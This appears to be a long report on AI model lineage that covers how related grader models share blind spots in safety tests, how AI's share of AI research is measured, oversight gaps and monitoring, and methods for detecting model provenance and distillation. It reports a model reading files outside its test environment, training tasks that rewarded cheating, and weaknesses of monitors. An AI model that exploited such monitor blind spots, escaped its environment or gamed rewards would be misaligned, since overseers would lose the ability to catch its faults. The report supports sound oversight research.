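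Model B gave Model C scores but didn't write any of its training text, which probably helps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, leakage was only 5.2% when student models learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers instead of from its writing. That training was fairly gentle, though, and a long run of reinforcement learning could have a stronger effect.

Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for writing. Safety grading may be closer to writing, because deciding whether medical advice is dangerous enough to fail a test is often a matter of judgment.

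### The same mistakes

An impartial grader will still pass a dangerous answer if it judges that answer correct. For safety testing, this is probably more serious than favouritism, because a blind spot shared by the grader and the model it tests can hide a fault completely, whereas a few points of leniency might change which of two similar models looks better.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

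κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models were.

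In one study, nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the better models also resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%.

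Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Better testers may therefore not solve the problem, because they may also share more of the tested model's blind spots. The study can't show why this happens, and the models it compared are now old.

Other studies point the same way:

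- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of tests, a Llama model and another Llama model built on a related base gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.
- *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and on seven of these at least 36 chose the same wrong answer.
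- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some wrong answers that they gave with high confidence. It had only 46 questions to compare, too few to settle much.

Some of these shared mistakes may come from wrong answer keys, which would make every good model look wrong in the same way. But wrong keys can't easily explain why some pairs agree much more than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer that picked one as an independent check on the other would have gained almost nothing.

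### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the figure is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The pair now misses 5.5% of faults, more than five times as many.

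Model C went through two checks, first its training and then its safety test. Suppose it starts with 1,000 faults, Model B would miss 10% of them, and training removes every fault Model B penalises. The 100 faults that remain are all ones Model B has already missed, so how many the safety test finds depends on who grades it.

| Grader of the safety tests, missing 10% of all faults | Correlation with Model B's misses | Faults found | Faults left at release |
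|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| A partly related model | 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| Model B again | 1 | 0 | 100 |

If Model B is the grader, the developer gets a perfect test result and releases the model with the most faults. The result would be the same if training had removed all 1,000 faults.

The real correlation would be lower than 1 because Model B gave only 70% of Model C's training scores, its verdicts probably vary a little between runs, and a safety test may require it to look for different things. At a correlation of 0.9, the test would find nine of the 100 faults. Goel and colleagues' κ can't simply replace ρ in the formula, because it measures agreement on exam questions, not on missed faults.

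A grader's independence can matter more than its accuracy. An unrelated grader that misses 30% of faults would leave 30 of Model C's 100 faults undetected, while the more accurate but partly related grader would leave 55.

A fail from a grader like Model B is also more believable than a pass. If Model B marks one of Model C's answers as dangerous, a person can read the answer and check, but nobody has a reason to check an answer that passed.

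### What developers say about their testers

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It also warned that staff might come to accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

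Anthropic judged the risk to be low for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. The reasoning is slightly circular, because the model had helped to repair some of the tests behind that finding, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisations Apollo Research and Andon Labs had also examined the model.

Later Claude models have had Claude testers too. Opus 4.6 served as a grader and transcript reviewer for Mythos Preview, according to the third-party summary *Claude Opus 4.6*. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes the arrangement in much more detail:

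- **Writing the tests.** The automated audit used about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people.
- **Running them.** Claude Mythos 5, the previous model, and a version of it trained only to be helpful played the investigator in about 4,100 sessions for each model tested. They could rewind a conversation to try something else.
- **Grading.** Mythos 5 also scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour.
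- **Checking the training runs.** Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating during reinforcement learning.
- **Reviewing the report.** Mythos 5 read a draft of the alignment section, compared it with internal discussions, and wrote a short opinion for publication.

Readers learn a good deal from this disclosure about evaluation, the part of a model's lineage that the EU's public summary leaves out. It includes the statement that Mythos 5 is "a different model from the ones this system card evaluates". That is true, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters much less if the models are closely related.

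Anthropic writes in the card that, except where marked, it avoided using the same tools, prompts and detailed scenarios in training and in testing. But the card's section on training data doesn't name any contributing models, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5 shaped Mythos 5.1 before testing it, as Model B did with Model C.

OpenAI gives less detail about which models do its automated testing. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Human experts and outside testers also took part. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions only "our latest internal red-teaming attackers". The attackers' lineage matters more when they find nothing than when they find a working jailbreak, because anyone can confirm a jailbreak by trying it.

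### The case for AI testers

People couldn't do this much testing. At half an hour for each of Anthropic's 4,100 sessions, testing one model would take a person 2,050 hours, more than a working year. A developer that gave up AI testers would have to run far fewer tests, and would miss faults for that reason instead. Chan and colleagues point out that AI tools could eventually oversee research better and more cheaply than people. These tools can also watch other agents continuously, which few human employees would put up with. But Chan and colleagues add that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss mistakes introduced by AI.

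AI reviewers do find real problems. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft card was accurate but left out some known weaknesses of the audit and mentioned two incidents only as part of a total. Anthropic published these criticisms and replied to them. The example is encouraging, but it provides no evidence about faults that Mythos 5 might share with its successor.

Human graders are an imperfect standard too. Awuni and colleagues recruited three graduate-level researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, and excluded one who failed preset quality criteria. The other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, so an AI grader that disagreed with one of them a third of the time would match that person's judgments about as often as the other human did.

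Developers can also reduce the problem without giving up AI testers, and the easiest way to dilute favouritism is to mix models from several developers. If one judge in a panel of four gives its relative an extra 6.7 points and the others are neutral, the panel's average rises by only about 1.7. Awuni and colleagues found that other panels reached a different result from a balanced one in 18.5% of comparisons, so the choice of judges matters. A mixed panel does less to address shared mistakes, which Goel and colleagues found even between different developers' models. Using one may also require a developer to show transcripts of an unreleased model to a rival's model.

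Correcting the grades afterwards can also help. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human ones on answers from models trained on GPT output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model than it wrongly preferred the other model. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut this gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers, although removing style had helped in their other experiment.

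The cheapest safeguard is to have people check a sample, but the sample has to come from the answers where grading errors are likely. Suppose Model B graded 10,000 of Model C's answers and wrongly passed 50, all of them medical. If staff regrade 100 answers at random, as in the sample record for Model C, they have about a 39% chance of seeing any of the 50 (1 − 0.995^100). They would need to regrade about 600 for a 95% chance. If only 500 of the answers are medical, a random 100 from those would almost certainly include several of the 50.

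Outside testers can find problems that internal testers miss. One of Anthropic's partners caught Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, reading files outside its test environment, and then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic hadn't caught this behavior in its internal evaluations. The behavior was possible because the partner's environment happened to contain a security hole, so the case is better evidence for using different tests than for using unrelated graders.

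A tester also has to be capable enough to find the flaws. Anthropic had used older, weaker models to look for loopholes in its computer-use training tasks, but they missed some that Mythos 5.1 later found. When Anthropic audited the tasks again, about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It has since found that weaker models catch more of these loopholes when given more computing time and better instructions.

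### What to state, and how to find out more

For each important set of safety tests, a developer should state:

- which models wrote, ran and graded the tests, with exact versions
- whether any of them also supplied training text or reward signals, or came from the same family as the new model
- whether the new model or a relative worked on the testing code
- how many results people checked, how they chose them, and how often they disagreed with the AI grader, with passes and fails counted separately
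- what outside testers or unrelated models found that the main graders had missed

None of this reveals a test question or a training method. Model C's sample record already covers the first two points. It includes the fact that staff regraded 100 results but leaves out how they picked them and what they found, which readers need most.

A developer could fairly easily measure how much relatedness matters in safety testing. It could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that Model B judges one copy during training and Model D, an equally accurate model from another company, judges the other. It would then collect a few hundred answers from each copy that human experts agree are dangerous, mix them with safe ones, and have both judges grade them all with the sources hidden. Adding two graders that played no part in the training, one from Model B's family and one from neither family,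 would show whether family still matters without that involvement.

If Model B misses more dangerous answers from the copy it trained, and Model D misses more from the other copy, the relationship must be the cause, because a generally poor grader would do badly on both. About 200 dangerous answers from each copy would usually be enough to tell a 10% miss rate from a 20% one. The results would also give a value of ρ for each pair of graders, which developers could use in place of the invented 0.5. Academics could try this with small open models, but the judges that developers use to train their best models are mostly private, so developers would have to run the full version themselves or give an outside evaluator access.

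## Whether AI's share of the work can be measured

Research work is the hardest kind of contribution to report, and a company could truthfully give very different answers about how much of a new model was made by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026, but the two companies counted different things.

### What the companies count

The simplest measure is AI's share of the code. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's production code, or over 90% if scripts and experimental code count too.

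Code is easy to count but is a poor measure of research. Anthropic reported in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that code per engineer had risen eightfold, but cautioned that this overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

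Anthropic tried to measure more than code in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the first measure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
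2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude grader rated the automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works alone).

At AL4, AI does most of the task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. This work, which Anthropic describes as led by Claude, rose from under 1% of the total in February 2026 to about 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

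Claude was therefore rating Claude's work, using records that probably miss much of what people discuss in person. The result also depends heavily on the boundary between collaborating and leading, because at least 64% of the work was rated just below it. If a stricter or looser grader moved a tenth of that work across the boundary, the headline figure would change by more than six points. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to explain that way unless the grading itself changed, so the trend is more believable than the exact level.

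OpenAI measures its agents' work by time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a researcher who runs four agents at once for six hours uses three agent-workdays, whatever the agents achieve. An agent that spends the afternoon repairing its own mistake counts for as much as one that finds a better training method. The Rundown AI makes the same point and adds that the human side of the ratio includes people in research support roles.

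OpenAI's less prominent findings are more useful here. High-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title that sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports from this follow-up that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

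### Ninety, twenty or zero

Suppose a team spends a month on a new model. AI writes 900 of the 1,000 lines of code, leads 20 of the 100 tasks, and makes none of the five launch decisions. The team can truthfully report that AI did 90%, 20% or 0% of the work. If its agents ran for three hours for every hour people worked, it could also report three agent-workdays per human workday.

These numbers differ partly because AI is better at some kinds of work than others. In a workshop report, Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of a research engineer, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from those of a research scientist, such as forming hypotheses and allocating computing power. They found that AI was most valuable for the engineering tasks. A count of code lines covers almost only engineering, while a count of launch decisions leaves engineering out.

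The team can also change its figures without changing its work. If it splits one of the AI-led tasks into ten smaller ones, AI now leads 29 tasks out of 109, or 27%. If it counts another 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all written by AI, the code share rises from 90% to 95%.

A deeper problem is that AI changes which work gets done. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and carried out 53 interviews. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a summary of the results, reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't otherwise have been done, including small fixes and nice-to-have tools. This work raises AI's share of all tasks, but the next model might have been nearly as good without it. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason.

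### METR's estimate of the speed-up

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR asked how much faster the company's models were improving than before and how much of the difference was due to AI, rather than trying to measure AI's share of the work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

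The main measure that METR could publish was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such a scale and now gain 20, its pace has doubled. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI supplies 80 of the 100 percentage points of extra speed, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it.

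The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up were redacted.

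People outside the company would have struggled to detect the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress could explain the public models alone. That explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's public wording obscured how close its estimate was to a doubling of research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a doubling. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above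 two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that the company already has.

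### From faster workers to faster progress

Staff at Anthropic informally report that internal models speed up their own work about 12 times. METR's estimate is only two times, but Cotra shows how both figures could be right.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose that, before AI helped, better software and more computing power each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one unit, software must contribute three to double the total to four, so software progress has to triple.

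Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple model is

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same. Cotra considers multiplying software progress by two to three, which would take four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements are made first.

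Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic had argued that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times larger than it was seeing, or about 40 by the post's estimate. So if a company reports that its researchers work five times as fast, readers could conclude that progress has doubled or that it has barely changed, depending on which estimate they use.

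The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 only weakly supports either number. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR gave a staff survey little weight because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down in some cases.

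### The oversight gap

None of these figures shows whether people still control the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues for the research organisation GovAI, proposes metrics for this control as well as for automation. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

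Suppose a team's work needs 40 hours of careful review a week and gets 30, a gap of ten hours. The team then brings in agents, which produce so much more work that 120 hours of review are needed. The agents also free 60 hours of staff time, so people could spend 90 hours on review. They spend 50 and use the other 40 to start new experiments. The gap grows from ten hours to 70, even though the team spends 20 more hours a week on review than before.

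The need for review isn't a known number, though this example treats it as one. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so Chan and colleagues examine whether the need is rising or falling and don't try to calculate its absolute level. Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But people become less familiar with the work, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential.

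Five of the proposed metrics are especially relevant to a lineage record. The first is how much a company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run. For each decision, the company could note whether AI advised, drafted the plan or made the choice.

Retrospectives on oversight effectiveness re-examine work that has already passed review. If a team later finds that AI-written code had 50 defects and its reviewers had caught 40 of them, the catch rate was 80%. Of Chan and colleagues' oversight metrics, this is the one that tests whether review works, but they think it would also take companies the most effort.

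In a subversion incident, an AI system undermines the people or controls meant to restrain it. The other two metrics are how researchers divide their time and how the company divides its computing power.

| Metric | What it misses | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Managers who approve whatever AI recommends | The plans, messages and approvals behind a sample of decisions |
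| Oversight effectiveness | Defects that nobody has found yet | Whether reviewers catch errors planted for the purpose |
| Subversion incidents | Anything the monitoring doesn't detect | Incident logs, and staged attempts to get past the monitoring |
| Researcher time | How carefully people used the hours | Time-tracking data, compared with records of code and reviews |
| Compute | Who chose the experiments, and whether they were useful | Data centre logs |

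Anthropic's September figures show how hard incident counts are to interpret. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the system missed a lot. Readers could tell which is true only if Anthropic published how many planted violations its monitoring catches.

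Compute is the easiest of the five to audit, but the total can stay about the same while its allocation changes a lot. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model to more secure research environments. The compute allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models, so the total hardly changed. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of the compute doesn't reflect how much effort goes into it.

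Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work are rising, that is much more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive figures in confidence, as would happen under several proposals for regular filings.

### Who made the improvement?

Better counting wouldn't settle how much of a result to attribute to AI. Suppose Model C's developer is working on a successor. An agent proposes ten changes to the training method, a researcher picks one, and a second agent writes the code. The change raises the new model's test score by three points, and none of the other nine would have raised it.

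One way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without each contributor. Suppose one agent proposes a change, a researcher chooses to try it, a second agent writes the code, and the new model scores three points higher. The gain required both the proposal and the researcher's choice, so the first agent and the researcher each get credit for all three points, which makes six points of credit for a three-point improvement. The second agent gets no points because the researcher could have written the code in a week, so it saved a week of work but didn't raise the score.

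The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would give the first agent and the researcher 1.5 points each. These shares add up to the correct total, but the even split comes from the rule's definition of fairness rather than from any measurement. The answer would also change if the researcher would have had the same idea a month later.

How people and AI divide the work of proposing, choosing and carrying out is easier to observe. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people typically decided most of what to do, while Claude decided most of how to do it. This division may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment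 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

For the successor to Model C, a record of who decided and who checked might include these rows:

| Decision | Proposed by | Chosen by | Carried out by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the training method | Agent | Researcher, from ten options | Agent | A second researcher, who repeated one experiment |
| Loosen the reward for medical answers | Agent | Agent, with no approval needed | Agent | Nobody |
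| Release the model | Staff | Chief executive | Staff | Outside testers |

A summary might correctly list AI as proposing 67% of these decisions and making 33% of them. Neither figure would direct a reader to the second row, where an agent changed what the model learned about medical advice and nobody checked the change. Someone investigating a fault needs that row much more than the percentages.

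A list of decisions can't include each of the thousands of small choices behind a model, so a company would need a rule for which ones count. The rule could cover any decision that changes a reward signal or a safety test, or commits more than 1% of the training budget. A list is also a poor way to follow a trend, whereas a percentage calculated by the same method every quarter would show automation rising even if the method was rough.

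### A common yardstick

Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to a common definition than they appear from their figures. Anthropic takes its automation levels from the research group Epoch AI, and OpenAI takes its list of research activities from the same group. The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A shared measure could rate the level of automation in each phase for a fixed list of tasks, weighting each task by the hours people spent on it before they had agents. Splitting a task into ten would then not change the result, because the parts would share the original task's weight. Each company would publish six figures, one for each phase, and readers would see whether AI had moved from building to deciding.

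Outsiders would need to check the ratings. If they regraded 400 tasks chosen at random and found that AI led 26% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. A result of 15% would show that Claude had overstated how many tasks AI led. Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor these metrics, so they could do the regrading.

The speed of AI progress needs a separate measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of what makes them useful for research. Two companies' loss curves are also directly comparable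 only if both test on the same text and use the same units. Even then, a steeper curve wouldn't show whether AI or people had made it steeper.

An experiment could measure AI's share of the work. A developer would randomly assign 60 small research projects, half to teams using its newest agents and half to teams using models from a year earlier. All the teams would get the same computing power and deadline. Outside evaluators would then score the resulting improvements on unpublished tests, without knowing which teams had produced them. If the teams with older models did nearly as well, METR's 80% figure would look much too high, and something else would have to explain Anthropic's faster progress.

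The trial would be expensive, since half the teams would spend weeks working with worse tools, and it would reveal little about projects that take a year. The developer running it would also have to stop the two groups from sharing code. But the trial wouldn't depend on lines of code, staff surveys or a model's assessment of its own work, and if Anthropic and OpenAI both ran it, outsiders could compare their results.

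## Whether outsiders can check a lineage statement

Outsiders can often tell that a new model started from an older model's weights, and sometimes that it was trained on another model's text. They can hardly ever tell which model wrote the new model's training code or graded its safety tests, unless the developer lets them see its internal records.

### Comparing what two models write

A provenance test checks whether one model derives from another. The simplest kind only requires sending prompts to both models. Fine-tuning usually changes a model fairly little, so a fine-tuned copy should continue a sentence the way its parent does more often than an unrelated model would.

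Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They give both models the same short, random pieces of text, avoiding any with an obvious next word, and count how often the models pick the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers repeat the count with control models, which have similar abilities to the suspected parent but can't be ancestors of the model under test. For each control model i, the null hypothesis is

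μ ≤ μᵢ,

where μ is how often the tested model agrees with the suspected parent and μᵢ is how often it agrees with the control. The test reports a link only if it can reject this hypothesis for every control, after a correction for running several tests at once.

Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 1,350 of 3,000 prompts (45%) and with the most similar control on 1,200 (40%). The average of the two rates is 42.5%, so

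z = (0.45 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.425 × 0.575 / 3000) ≈ 3.9.

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 22,000 tests. With only 300 prompts and the same percentages, z would be about 1.2, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. None of the models had more than about 4 billion weights, so the test might do better or worse on frontier models. The choice of controls also matters. With four picked at random, only 55% of the reported links were real in one set of models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied set. Two medical models can agree because both have medical knowledge, and without another medical model as a control, the test may wrongly report that they are related.

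*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs detailed access to the suspected parent but only ordinary text from the other model. Both tests assume that nobody has altered the tested model to defeat them.

The developer of the hypothetical Model C trained it from scratch, so a test like this could support the entry "Weights: none" in its lineage record, at least for the possible parent models the auditor tested. The test isn't designed to detect the text that Model A rewrote or the scores that Model B gave.

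### Looking for an undeclared teacher

A student model copies no weights from its teacher, so the evidence is fainter. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that they could rarely identify a teacher from the student alone. They did much better when they also had an earlier version of the student. For each candidate teacher, they calculated

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the new version,

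with both losses, or prediction errors, measured on that teacher's text. Suppose the loss on one candidate's text falls from 1.20 to 0.90, and the loss on another's falls from 1.10 to 1.00. The scores are 0.30 and 0.10. If the gap of 0.20 is clearly above a threshold set using models with known teachers, the method names the first candidate.

The researchers trained 19 small student models and gave the method four candidate teachers for each. When the teacher was known to be among the four, the method identified it every time. It also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models that other developers had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1.

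Deciding whether a model had any teacher at all was harder. The method detected all 12 students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, but only one of the seven students of a Llama model. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list, so the correct result was no match. The method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases when the threshold was set without other students of the same teacher. Using those students to set the threshold eliminated these errors.

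The method also needs extensive access to the teacher. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method could no longer identify it as the teacher. Many closed models don't show their full reasoning. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had many teachers in several stages.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, report a preliminary test for whether a suspect model was distilled from a particular teacher model. They train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then see which group the suspect resembles. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, but they tried it with only one teacher and one type of student.

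### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can also mark its models' text so that models trained on it pick up the mark. When a model writes, several next words are often equally good, and the model picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's new models instead use a secret key and the few preceding words to make that choice. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words in a long passage fit the pattern. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act and is also adding it to models released before August 2026.

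A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked text can pick up a faint trace of the watermark. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta developed a way to find this trace. They asked each student about 1,900 mathematics questions and calculated how training on its answers would change the weights of a small, clean model. They did the same for text that the teacher wrote with its real key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes common to all such text, they ranked the 1,000 keys by how closely each matched the student.

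If the student had never seen text written with the real key, that key would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it would come first only once in 1,000 tests. The real key came first for 79% of 1,200 students with the watermark setting easiest to detect, and for 45% with the hardest. With the best earlier method, the figures were 29% and about 1% at the same false alarm rate.

These students had at most 8.2 billion weights, and all had learned mathematics from a watermarked teacher. The test worked well only when the teacher's text made up much of the training data and the auditor asked about the subject the student had learned from it. It would probably miss a model that contributed only a little of the data. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen the trace by having the teacher choose words that would be especially detectable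 in a student.

The auditor needs the key, or the help of the company that has it. Anthropic also warns that code holds less of the watermark than ordinary prose, because a program often has only one correct next word. And a trace doesn't show how the text reached the student model. A developer might have collected it from Claude on purpose, or bought a dataset without knowing that Claude had written part of it.

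### Comparing weights and tokenizers

An auditor who has the files of two models can directly compare their weights. Training from scratch begins with random values, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. A fine-tuned copy keeps much of the pattern in its parent's weights.

Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, released a free tool for this in 2026 called the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the two models' designs. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines five measurements of the weights into a score from 0 to 1:

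- how the lists of numbers that represent tokens relate to each other
- how large those numbers are
- the values in small layers that fine-tuning barely changes
- how the strength of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely the values of corresponding weights match

The kit also compares tokenizers but doesn't use the result in its verdict. Developers often reuse a tokenizer without reusing any weights. StableLM and Pythia, for example, have the same tokenizer but were trained independently.

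Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it got four wrong. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as rebuilding a model's vocabulary or shrinking it from 12 layers to four. The kit correctly matched every ordinary fine-tuned model, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. Cisco chose the test pairs and has a commercial interest in customers worrying about where their models come from, so an independent test would be useful.

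When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels two models as unrelated, because a mistaken link could lead to a licensing accusation. It also defines provenance more narrowly than lineage. Provenance includes formal distillation but not training on synthetic data alone, so a model that only wrote training text wouldn't count.

### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

Cisco and VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behaviour, tested their tools on NVIDIA's Nemotron family of models in *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026). According to the models' documentation, NVIDIA built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own weights.

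Cisco's kit compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 closest relatives in Cisco's collection and the 100 closest in VAIL's, then counted how many were Qwen models.

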